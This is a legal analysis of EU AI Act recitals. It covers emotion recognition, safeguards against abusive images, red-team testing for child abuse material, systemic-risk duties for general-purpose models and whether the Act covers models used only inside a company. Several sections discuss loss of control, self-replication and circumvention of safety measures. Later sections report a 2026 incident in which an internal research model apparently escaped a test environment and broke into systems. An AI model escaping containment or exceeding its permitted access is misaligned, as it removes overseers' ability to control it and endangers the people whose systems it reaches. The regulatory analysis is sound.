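Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue, for example in systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. This exclusion can be valuable because Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and many other emotion recognition systems are high-risk.

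The recital passes all three steps. It clearly interprets a word in the article, "emotions", and it doesn't narrow the article because few people would call fatigue an emotion. A haulage company that uses a camera to detect drooping eyelids could defend itself on the article's wording alone. The company could also rely on the safety exception to the ban, although the system would still be high-risk if it did infer emotions.

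Other states, such as stress and boredom, are harder to classify because the recital lists them neither as emotions nor as physical states. They have physical signs, but an employer usually measures them to learn how workers feel. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the recital's list of emotions, which includes anger, shame and satisfaction, is not exhaustive, and describes the scope of the ban as not entirely straightforward.

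A call centre could not avoid the ban by calling its irritation detector a fatigue monitor. Recital 18 excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. That condition follows from the definition, which depends on the system's purpose. The exclusion covers software that reports that an employee is speaking loudly, but not software that reports that she is angry.

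### When safeguards against abusive images are adequate

A general image generator can produce both kinds of material that Article 5 now bans, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so Article 5(1a) limits the ban on selling. The ban applies if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse.

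Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists possible safeguards, including removing abusive images from training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. Preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output, taking account of foreseeable attempts to evade them.

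Reducing a likelihood is less demanding than reliably preventing an outcome, so the recital seems to soften the article. A provider would argue that "reliably" doesn't mean "always", since no known filter stops every prompt. The recital repeats the article's phrase "reliably prevent" a few lines earlier, which suggests that legislators saw no conflict. Under Recital 14, the ban is a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and business partly because providers need only take reasonable and adequate measures. Requiring perfect filters would undermine that justification.

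The provider's argument only partly succeeds, because "sufficiently" doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. The word "reproducible" in the article sets a limit. Suppose testers send an image generator 10,000 prompts designed to obtain intimate images of real people, and 4,000 succeed without safeguards but 50 succeed with modern filters. The filters have reduced the success rate by almost 99%, from 40% to 0.5%.

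If all 50 successes came from one trick that works nearly every time, anyone who learned it could reproduce the result, and the filters would not reliably prevent it. A court should then find a breach even though the overall rate was low. If the successes were scattered, and the same prompts usually failed when repeated, the provider would have a good case that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood. On this reading, the recital explains the article without weakening it. The rule that penalties need a clear legal basis would also protect the provider in a borderline case, though only against a fine, not an order to improve the filters.

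The recital does not seem to make the duty stricter by requiring state-of-the-art safeguards. The article doesn't mention the state of the art, and under the recital, measures are adequate "if" they meet its description, so meeting it is one way to comply but not necessarily the only way. A provider would satisfy the article with old-fashioned filters that reliably blocked prohibited images, but would not satisfy even the recital with the latest filters if they demonstrably failed.

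The recital is more lenient toward developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The article requires safeguards to correct observed or reported misuse, which is difficult once thousands of people have their own copies. Under Recital 12, corrective measures should be reasonable for the specific system, including how the provider released it, for example as open source. The word "reasonable" in the article can be read this way. But the recital relaxes only the duty to correct misuse, so a developer would still need adequate preventive safeguards when it released the system.

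Some services legitimately produce intimate images of consenting adults. Under Recital 12, their safeguards should include reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. No article requires a record of consent, but the ban applies unless that person has given specific, informed and explicit consent. A service that accepted any uploaded photograph without checking would foreseeably produce images of people who had not agreed. Recital 12 therefore explains what counts as an adequate safeguard, although a provider could check consent in another way.

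### Testing for child abuse material

A provider may have to try to make its system produce prohibited images to find out whether its safeguards work. It can use consenting volunteers to test for intimate images of adults, but it has no such option for child sexual abuse material, and trying to generate that material may itself be a crime.

Article 5(1)(bb) makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers conduct the law permits, such as some police work. Under Recital 13, this includes the legitimate use of AI for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to check that it complies. However, the article leaves the defence to national law, so the recital cannot add one for private testers if a member state's criminal code has none.

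Article 5(1a) offers another route, because the ban on use depends on the deployer's purpose. A tester's purpose can be described as checking whether the safeguard makes the system refuse, even though the immediate aim of each prompt is to obtain an image. Recital 13 supports that interpretation, and the word "purpose" is broad enough to allow it.

This would protect the tester only from the AI Act's own penalties. Recital 15 confirms that the ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws, including criminal law. A provider in a country without a suitable defence would be safer testing whether the system refuses a request and stopping it before it generates an image.

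## General-purpose AI models: which safety expectations bind

The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, well ahead of the rules for high-risk systems. The articles on these duties are short, and much of the detail is in the recitals. Article 55, for example, requires providers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks, but only Recital 110 lists what those risks might be.

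Under Articles 51 and 52, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities when a company used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that the company can still argue that the model's specific characteristics should keep it out of the category. Article 53 contains the duties for all general-purpose models, including the one on copyright. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must verify that the provider has met its obligations.

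For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* adds four duties. The provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents;
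- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The European Parliament and Council did not change these five articles or the definition of systemic risk in 2026, so the wording that the original recitals explain is still in place. The official text doesn't pair recitals with articles, but Mishcon de Reya prints Recitals 114 and 115 alongside Article 55, and most of the other pairs are easy to find. The table sorts the main expectations.

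| Recital | Anchor provision | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106: EU copyright policy even for training abroad | Article 53(1)(c) | Explains an open article, but scholars dispute this | The article doesn't mention where training takes place |
| 110: loss of control, self-replication | Articles 3(65) and 55(1)(b) | Explains an open article | "Safety", "public security" and "sources" can cover them |
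| 110: weapons and offensive cyber capabilities | Articles 3(65) and 55(1)(b) | Explains an open article | "Public security" covers both |
| 110: harmful bias | Articles 3(65) and 55(1)(b) | Explains an open article, but sometimes conflicts | Weaker models are biased too |
| 111: count computation for synthetic data | Article 51(2) | Explains an open article | "Used for its training" can include making training data |
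| 112: notify before training ends if the model will qualify | Article 52(1) | Stated in an article | The two weeks can start when the provider knows this |
| 113: Commission may designate models that nobody notified | Article 52(1) | Stated in an article | The article gives the same power |
| 114: duties also cover models inside products | Article 3(63) | Stated in an article | The definition ignores how a provider markets the model |
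| 114: documented adversarial testing | Article 55(1)(a) | Stated in an article | The article uses nearly the same words |
| 114: evaluation before first release | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Explains an open article | Providers must assess the risks of placing a model on the market |
| 114: independent external testing, as appropriate | Article 55(1)(a) | Explains an open article, weakly | The article regulates how to test and not who tests |
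| 114: measures across the model's whole life | Article 55(1)(b) | Explains an open article | The article lists development, marketing and use |
| 114: monitoring after release | Article 55(1)(b) and (c) | Explains an open article | Providers must assess risks from use and track incidents |
| 115: report every serious incident to national authorities | Article 55(1)(c) | Conflicts with an article | The article requires this only "as appropriate" |
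| 115: protection of weights against theft and leaks | Article 55(1)(d) | Explains an open article | The weights are part of "the model" |
| 115: security of training data sets | None | Stands alone in a recital | The article protects the model and its physical infrastructure |

Recital 111 can decide whether a company has the Article 55 duties. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^24 operations to pre-train a model, 1 × 10^24 to fine-tune it, and 1.5 × 10^24 to have an older model write training examples. The total is 9 × 10^24 without the examples, below the 10^25 threshold, and 1.05 × 10^25 with them, just above it. Article 51(2) counts computation "used for its training", and the company could argue that writing examples was a use of the older model. But the recital expressly includes synthetic data generation, and the article's wording allows that reading, so the company should notify the Commission.

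Bias illustrates the limits of Recital 110. The definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a small model can discriminate against job applicants just as badly. The recital can't remove that condition, so a provider would have to assess bias as a systemic risk only where the model's unusual capabilities made the harm possible or much worse.

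Recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation mistakenly cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, as the provision that lets providers rely on codes of practice. The correct provision is Article 55(2), so the mistake doesn't affect providers' rights.

### Loss of control

Loss of control counts as a systemic risk under Article 3(65) only if it meets three conditions. The easiest to satisfy is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Small models also ignore instructions, but only a very capable one could escape a sealed test environment or obtain the computing power to run copies of itself.

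The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through reasonably foreseeable harm to public security. A model that broke into hospital computers would harm public security whether or not a criminal had told it to. In 2024 a provider could have called such behaviour speculative and therefore not reasonably foreseeable. That argument became much harder to make after the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026.

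Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it to their customers. A tendency to disobey instructions can spread this way, because products built on the model may inherit it. But a single copy that escapes from a laboratory harms people who never bought anything, so a provider could argue that this risk doesn't spread along the value chain. The Commission could answer that the condition applies to the risk and not to each incident, since the trait that led one copy to escape is probably present in the copies on sale. That answer doesn't work for a model the provider never releases, whose legal position depends partly on Recital 97.

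The wording of the definition therefore covers most forms of loss of control, but a regulator would have to argue that each condition is met. Recital 110, as the European Commission reproduces it, makes that argument easier to make. It mentions control issues, self-replication and models that train other models, and it lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. Annex XIII, which is binding, supports this point because its criteria for designating models include their level of autonomy and the tools they can use.

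The recital identifies loss of control as a systemic risk less directly than it does other dangers. Its opening sentence states that systemic risks include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. Loss of control comes two sentences later, among risks that "international approaches have so far identified". A provider would have only a weak argument that the legislature was reporting a debate there and had not accepted that loss of control is a systemic risk. The sentence begins "In particular" and follows two sentences about systemic risks, so it would have little purpose if the listed dangers were not examples of them. But as with the list of extraordinary circumstances in Wallentin-Hermann, an example on the list is not automatically covered, and each model still has to meet the definition.

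#### Is there a duty to assess it?

The best argument for a duty to assess loss of control relies on the words "including their sources" in Article 55(1)(b). Even if loss of control is not a systemic risk in itself, it could cause a major accident or cyberattack. If a provider tests whether criminals could use its model to attack an electricity grid, but not whether the model might do so while pursuing some other task, it has left out one source of the harm. The article also covers "possible" risks, so a provider can't skip the assessment just because it thinks the danger unlikely.

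There are several arguments against a duty:

- **Silence.** No article mentions control over a model, and a penalty needs a clear legal basis.
- **Discretion.** Carey argues that the Act delegates key decisions about the content of systemic risk to providers. If so, a provider that considered loss of control and dismissed it has used a discretion that the legislature gave it.
- **Codes.** Article 56(2) leaves it to codes of practice to identify the types of systemic risk, which suggests that legislators didn't regard Recital 110 as a fixed list.
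- **Drafting history.** The Parliament's 2023 position would have required developers of foundation models to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility", meaning roughly that people can correct the model. The final Act has no such requirement.

These arguments support a provider's freedom to choose its methods and reach its own conclusions about loss of control, but not to ignore it. Carey mainly criticizes the Act for leaving the category so open, and a category that open can hardly exclude a danger the legislature described. Codes are voluntary, so omitting a risk from a code couldn't remove it from the article. The Parliament's proposal was about how controllable a model had to be, whereas Article 55 requires an assessment. A court would probably find that providers must assess loss of control if their model is capable enough to make it a realistic source of serious harm.

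The European Commission's summary of the AI Act already gives models that could "escape human control" as an example of systemic risk. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines for general-purpose models, though it accepts that they aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that disagreed about loss of control might therefore have to challenge a decision in court.

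Relying on the articles alone, the Commission could demand that a provider assess whether its model might unintentionally cause a serious accident or intrusion. It would have to show that this was a possible source of systemic risk, probably by citing test results or earlier incidents. With Recital 110, it would need less such evidence, because the legislature had already identified the danger. It could also extend the demand to self-replication and the training of other models. If the assessment found a serious risk, Article 55 would require the provider to mitigate it.

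The Commission could not demand a guarantee that the model shares human intentions, or prescribe one research method for achieving this. Annex XI requires providers to describe any "alignment and fine-tuning" they have carried out, but this duty doesn't set a standard for the result.

### Independent outside testing

*Recital 114* says the Act should require providers to evaluate their models, particularly before first release, and to conduct adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Article 55(1)(a) doesn't specify who should do the testing.

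The phrase in Recital 114 would not have created a general duty to use outside testers even if legislators had copied it into the article. The word "or" lets a provider test internally, and "as appropriate" makes the choice depend on the circumstances. At most, the recital supports a narrower duty to bring in outsiders when internal testing would not be appropriate.

Whether the article can require outside testers depends on its reference to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A protocol can specify who applies a method as well as the method itself. Protocols for drug trials, for instance, often require that the doctors who judge the results don't know which patients received the drug. If the best available protocol for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons required testers from outside the company, the article would require a provider to use them,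 even though the recital cannot create that duty by itself.

The rest of the Act gives providers good arguments against a requirement for outside testing. Annex XI refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", which treats outside testing as optional. Article 43 requires an independent body to assess some high-risk systems, so the legislature could impose outside assessment when it wanted to. The Parliament's 2023 position mentioned involving independent experts in evaluating foundation models, though only as one example of an appropriate method, and the final article omits it. Providers can also cite *Puppinck*, in which the Court refused to add a procedural step that only a recital contained. But Article 55(1)(a), unlike the provision in that case, sets a flexible standard, the state of the art, which outside testing could help to meet.

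A company without chemists might ask its software engineers to test whether its model could help someone make nerve gas. The Commission could find that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art and cite Recital 114 in support of using outside specialists, but the company could also comply by hiring chemists. The recital is more useful if the problem is a lack of independence. If the managers who will earn a bonus for releasing the model on time also decide whether it has passed, hiring more staff under them would not make the testing independent. Outside testing might then be the only appropriate option, although the company could also argue for a separate internal team that reports to its board.

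The Commission's options are as follows:

- **On the articles alone**, it could demand documented adversarial tests and reject an evaluation that used outdated methods. It could also arrange outside testing itself. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code.
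- **With Recital 114**, it could ask a provider to justify relying on its own staff, and could treat outside testing as the natural remedy if they lacked skill or independence. The recital would also strengthen a demand for evaluation before release, which already has a basis in the duty to assess the risks of placing a model on the market.
- **It could not** require outside testing of every model, choose which private organisation a provider must hire, or find a breach of Article 55(1)(a) where internal testing had met the state of the art.

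Article 92, which lets the Commission evaluate models, weakens the claim that providers are left to assess their own models because the Act has no general duty of outside testing. But the Commission has to decide to use that power, whereas a testing duty on providers would apply to every model automatically.

### Weight security and the model's whole life

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. Article 55(1)(d) doesn't mention weights, but it requires adequate cybersecurity protection for "the model", and Article 53(2) lists the weights among a model's parameters. A company that protected its offices and servers but left the weights open to theft would not have protected the model. The duty to secure weights therefore doesn't depend on a recital.

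Recital 115, which Smuha reprints, describes this duty with three levels of firmness. Providers "should ensure" adequate protection and "should duly consider" threats including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft. Securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for example through access controls, "could" facilitate that protection. A provider would struggle to call its protection adequate if it ignored one of the listed threats, but it would have a good defence for choosing different security measures if they worked.

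Recital 115 adds most where it is unclear whether "cybersecurity" covers an incident. It includes accidental leaks, such as an employee uploading the weights to a public website by mistake, even without an attack. It also includes "circumvention of safety measures", which would cover a user tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon. Without the recital, a provider could argue that such tricks exploit the model's behaviour and have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Even then, the Commission could rely on the duty to mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b), so the recital mainly gives it a second legal basis.

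Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and training data is neither. A provider would have to protect the data only so far as tampering with it could damage the model or create a systemic risk. If a thief only copied the data, the recital's mention of data sets would not put the provider in breach of the article.

Some companies choose to publish their models' weights. The Act exempts many open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, so Article 55 applies to their providers in full. The Commission could not use the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) to prohibit all publication of weights, because Recital 115 refers to "unauthorised releases", which implies that a provider can authorise one. However, the provider must assess the risks of publishing under Article 55(1)(b), and Recital 110 lists release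 strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the relevant factors. Recital 112 adds that necessary measures may be harder to take after an open-source release. If an assessment showed that publication would create a serious risk that the provider could not reduce in any other way, the duty to mitigate could prohibit the provider from publishing that model's weights.

#### Before and after release

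Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures along a model's entire lifecycle. Article 55(1)(b) comes close to this because it covers risks from development, placing on the market and use. Recital 115 is more useful for reading Article 55(1)(d), which requires cybersecurity but mentions no stages. The recital extends cybersecurity over the whole lifecycle "if appropriate", which would include the weights of an unfinished model and of one the company has withdrawn but not deleted.

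In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for a legal commentary on general-purpose AI, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 55 and the Code of Practice together as requiring measures before a model's release. The phrase he quotes about the entire lifecycle is not in Article 55, but the article's reference to development supports the same conclusion. He treats whether the Act applies to models that a company never releases as a separate question.

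It is unclear whether a company has duties while it trains a model. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a company could argue that it has no duties during training, even though Article 55 covers the risks of development. The argument is weaker for a model that the company plans to sell. Article 52 can require notification before training is complete, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to the model until its release. In any case, a provider that releases a model can't excuse a missing assessment on the ground that the danger arose during development.

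Recital 114 gives monitoring after release as an example of how providers can keep assessing risks. Article 55 doesn't mention monitoring, but a provider can't assess risks from a model's use or track incidents if it learns nothing about how people use it. How much it can reasonably find out depends on how it supplies the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can look for signs of misuse, subject to data protection law. One that has published the weights may have to rely mainly on reports from users and researchers. Article 72 requires a formal monitoring plan for high-risk systems, but neither Article 55 nor Recital 114 extends that requirement to general-purpose models.

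Based on the articles alone, the Commission could require a provider to protect its weights against theft and assess risks from development through use. With the recitals, it could also require the provider to consider accidental leaks and attempts to bypass safeguards, protect unfinished and withdrawn models where appropriate, and have some way of detecting problems after release. It could not require a particular security product, a monitoring plan in the form Article 72 prescribes, or the protection of training data for its own sake.

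### Recital 106 and training abroad

One dispute over a recital in this part of the Act concerns copyright. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs by which rightsholders can stop companies from mining their works for data. The article doesn't mention where the training takes place. Under Recital 106, the obligation applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" of the training, so that no provider can gain an advantage in the EU through lower copyright standards. The law firm Freshfields connects this to the trilogues, where legislators apparently wanted to prevent a "race to the bottom".

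João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, rejects the approach of Recital 106. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a 2024 blog post, he cites *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, a case about cheese exports, for the rule that recitals cannot directly create rights or duties. He is also sceptical of the opposing view that the obligation has direct effect on companies outside the EU. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, adds that copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where training happens normally applies, while the AI Act regulates models made available in the EU. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports his view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) likewise finds that the recital appears to give Article 53 an effect abroad that the article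 doesn't mention. The European Copyright Society (2025) more broadly criticises the legal uncertainties that the copyright directive and the AI Act together leave.

The best defence of Recital 106 is that the copyright policy is a condition for selling in the EU. A company could train its model in California under American law, but would have to respect EU opt-outs if it wanted European customers. The article can be read this way because it requires a policy without limiting it to training in Europe. Quintais would reply that EU copyright law doesn't govern copying in California, so a policy to comply with that law has nothing to cover there. Both readings are plausible, so it is hard to call the recital's reading clearly contrary to the article's wording. But that reading would greatly enlarge the duty and conflict with an established principle of copyright.

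Quintais's point that recitals cannot create duties applies to safety recitals too, so Recital 114 could not by itself require outside testing. His point about territory does not apply to the safety duties in Article 55. That article doesn't depend on separate national safety law, and it covers risks to the EU that stem from a model's development, wherever that development happens. A provider that trained its model in California therefore couldn't use the territorial copyright argument to avoid assessing loss of control.

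If the Court accepted Recital 106, supporters of the safety recitals would gain a useful precedent, because Recital 106 stretches its article further than Recital 110 stretches the definition of systemic risk. If the Court rejected it because copyright is territorial, the safety recitals would be unaffected. If the Court instead held that a recital cannot extend a duty on a point the article does not address, the ruling would damage the case for outside testing, since Article 55(1)(a) does not specify who tests. That ruling would hardly affect the protection of weights, which Article 55 already requires.

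## Whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company

A company ordinarily becomes a model's provider, with the duties in Articles 53 and 55, when it places the model on the EU market. It may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it there, or never release it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) connects the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic to the unsettled question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

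No article of the AI Act states explicitly whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. The recitals discuss internal use, but they support both answers, in one case in consecutive sentences.

### The texts

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there, and to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. It doesn't mention putting a model into service.

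Article 3 defines both terms. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use". A company can therefore put a system into service without having a single customer, but this definition covers only systems. (A system is one or more models together with the software, tools and interfaces that make them usable.)

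Three provisions of the AI Act exclude some research and development. Article 2(6) excludes a system or model if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which its makers "specifically" developed it and put it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

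Recital 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reprints, contains four relevant statements:

- **Integration.** When a provider builds its own model into its own system and markets that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
- **Internal processes.** The model duties should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights.
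- **Systemic risk.** Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.
- **Research.** The definition of a general-purpose model should leave out models whose sole purpose, before marketing, is research, development and prototyping.

Recital 25 explains the research exclusions and separates scientific research from product-oriented research. Recital 109 excuses people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties of model providers.

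### Internal systems are the easier case

If a company builds an AI system and lets its staff in Dublin use it, but doesn't sell it, the company has supplied the system for its own use in the EU. It has therefore put the system into service, so Article 2(1)(a) applies, and no recital is needed to reach that conclusion. The company is also a deployer under Article 2(1)(b).

The Act's rules for AI systems usually place little burden on a company that uses a system only internally. A system that ranks job applicants will have to meet the high-risk rules, but a coding assistant or a research agent is normally not high-risk. The duties to evaluate a model, look for loss of control and protect the weights fall on model providers. The Act's effect on companies with powerful unreleased models therefore depends almost entirely on whether those duties also apply to models used only internally.

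### Pistillo's argument that the Act covers most internal use

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) makes the fullest case that the Act covers models used only inside a company. The chapter revises a memorandum that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in December 2025. Its argument about models has six steps, which don't all have the same legal footing.

1. A company that makes an AI system available to its own staff in the EU puts it into service. *This step rests on the articles.*
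2. A capable model is of little use to the company until it has tools, computing power, data and permissions, and supplying these means building the model into a system. *This is a factual claim, and the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) fits it.*
3. Once the company puts that system into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. *This step rests on Recital 97.*
4. Article 2(1)(a) therefore covers the model as well as the system. *This follows from the third step and is no stronger than it.*
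5. The exclusion in Article 2(6) is narrow. *The words "specifically" and "sole" are in the article, but the contrast with product-oriented research comes from Recital 25.*
6. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when internal use begins. *The article supports this for systems, and Recital 25 confirms it.*

On this view, the only models outside the Act before release are those that no one has built into a working system and those made solely for science. Pistillo adds that any other reading would distort the Act, because it would then cover internal systems that contain weak, specialised models but not those that contain the most capable ones. This overstates the distortion, because the first step brings a system within the Act whatever model it contains, even if the model duties don't apply.

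Pistillo also offers an argument that doesn't rely on Recital 97. An EU regulation on deforestation defines "commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. If the term means the same in the AI Act, a company could place a model on the market by using it itself. He doubts that this fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market". The comparison can also weaken the argument, since the AI Act doesn't spell out a broad meaning as the deforestation regulation does.

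### The argument from the wording

The opposing argument can be made from the articles alone. They consistently refer to systems being placed on the market or put into service, but to models only being placed on the market. Article 2(1)(a) and the definition of "provider" in Article 3(3) both draw this distinction, and the definition of "putting into service" covers only systems. Because the omission occurs three times, it looks deliberate, like the missing condition on children's entry in the *TX* case about family benefits. If Recital 97 makes putting a system into service enough to trigger the model duties, it adds a trigger that the legislature left out, and under *Casa* a recital cannot create a rule.

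The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also fits this reading, because it presupposes that someone outside the company can obtain the model. Legislators elsewhere have covered internal use expressly when they wanted to. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) cites the bill and accepts that the EU Act's coverage of internal use is less obvious.

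Pistillo suggests that the legislature may have seen no need to mention putting models into service, because companies use models only through systems. This guess about intent may be right, but the evidence for it is the recital whose legal force is in dispute.

Whether the integration statement clearly contradicts the article depends on who receives the system. If a company sells a chatbot, its customers use the model through the chatbot, so it is natural to treat the model as on the market. The same is true if the company builds a single system to order for one bank, since that is still a commercial supply. The hard case is own use, where nobody outside the company receives anything. Because the integration statement applies in the other cases, a court could give it full effect without extending it to own use.

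Two details support this extension to internal use. Article 3(11) describes a company as supplying a system "for own use", so under the Act a company can supply something to itself. Recital 97 exempts some internal processes, which would hardly be necessary if internal use could never count. However, the Court of Justice drew a similar inference from the airlines' defence in *Sturgeon* and dropped it in *Nelson*, so the exemption is weak support by itself. Pistillo himself notes a difficulty with relying on Article 3(11), which refers to use "in the Union", while the definition for marketing refers to use "on the Union market".

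On balance, the broad reading stretches the article's wording but does not clearly contradict it. It is most plausible where internal use contributes to a product the company sells. For example, a model that maintains the code of a public chatbot affects the market even though customers never use it directly.

### Can either side use only half of Recital 97?

Pistillo relies on the integration statement, citing *Casa* for the view that a recital may help interpret a rule. He rejects Recital 109 as an unlawful derogation, citing seven judgments, including *Nilsson* and *TX*. He mentions the internal-processes exemption only in a footnote. A sceptic would say that he accepts recitals only when they widen the Act.

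Recital 109 fails the second step of the three-step test because it contradicts Article 2(6). The article exempts a model only if it is both developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under the recital, it would be enough to develop *or* use a model for that purpose, so a laboratory could take a general-purpose model, use it for research and have no obligations under the Act. The Court also tends to read safety exemptions narrowly, as in *Confédération paysanne*, which leads to the same result.

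If the articles plainly covered models in internal use, Recital 97's internal-processes exemption would be a derogation found only in a preamble, and it would have no effect under *Nilsson*. But the articles don't plainly cover such models, which is why Pistillo needs Recital 97 in his third step. Anyone who relies on a recital to establish a duty can't reject the limit in its next sentence as unauthorised, because both sentences interpret the same words, "placing on the market". The rule that exemptions are read narrowly doesn't change this, because it applies to exceptions from an existing duty, whereas Article 2(1)(a) determines where the duties begin.

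A consistent supporter of coverage should therefore accept both statements. Internal use of a model then counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights.

Companies must be consistent too. A company can coherently rely on the articles alone and argue that Recital 97 can't extend them. But if the court finds that the articles cover its model on their own terms, the company can't then claim the recital's exemption as an independent right. If the court instead relies on the recital's integration statement to cover the model, the company can claim the exemption in the alternative, because the court will have accepted Recital 97 as a guide to the term.

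Models with systemic risk, which matter most for safety, complicate this compromise. The statement that they should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations comes directly after the exemption and cites their potentially significant negative effects. The natural reading is that it removes the exemption for them. A company would answer that the "relevant" obligations are those that already apply, and that none apply to a model that isn't on the market. This answer is somewhat persuasive, because the statement doesn't explain how an unused or unintegrated model could come under the Act. It is much less persuasive once the model is part of a working system. If the integration statement is good law, Pistillo's conclusion holds for these models even when the company uses them only for internal paperwork.

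### Research, testing and the July incident

Many companies would prefer to argue that their unreleased models are research. Article 3(63) is the most promising provision for this argument because it doesn't include the word "sole". A developer that uses an unreleased model to design its successor could argue that it uses the model "for research", so the model isn't yet legally a general-purpose model.

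The phrase could also mean that the model must be the object of the research, not a tool for it. Recital 97's fourth statement adds the word "sole", which the phrase lacks, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not be exempt. The recital explains an open phrase and narrows an exemption from safety rules, as in *Confédération paysanne*, although the AI Act has no equivalent of the environmental treaty rules that strengthened that judgment. In any case, the exemption lasts only until the model is on the market, so the dispute again depends on the integration statement.

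Article 2(6) is less useful to these companies. Pistillo separates scientific from product-oriented research by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year as scientific, and work such as scaling up production in a pilot plant as product-oriented. On this analogy, a small model that researchers train to study how models compute would qualify for the exclusion, but a model that improves the company's training process would not.

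He admits that scale is a doubtful criterion, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. A company would also point to Recital 159 of the GDPR, under which scientific research is interpreted broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. But that recital concerns a different act, and a general model that staff also use for other tasks is not "specifically" developed for the "sole" purpose of scientific research, however science is defined.

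Article 2(8) is probably the closest fit for the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had only been testing the internal research model, its testing exclusion would apply even on Pistillo's reading. If staff in the EU were already using the model in a working system, the exclusion would have ended before the test began. Whether the exclusion applies may therefore depend on how OpenAI had used the model before the test, not on the break-in.

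The Commission could try to rely on the exception for testing "in real world conditions", but Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An unplanned escape hardly fits that definition. OpenAI's wording also implies that other models had smaller roles. If any of them were already on the EU market, the duties in Article 55 applied to them whether or not the Act covers models used only inside a company.

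### What the Commission has said

In April 2025, the European Commission listed "placing on the market" among the concepts its guidelines on general-purpose models needed to clarify, according to the consultation text reproduced by Open Future (2025). It published the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that July. According to the Commission's summary of the guidelines, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

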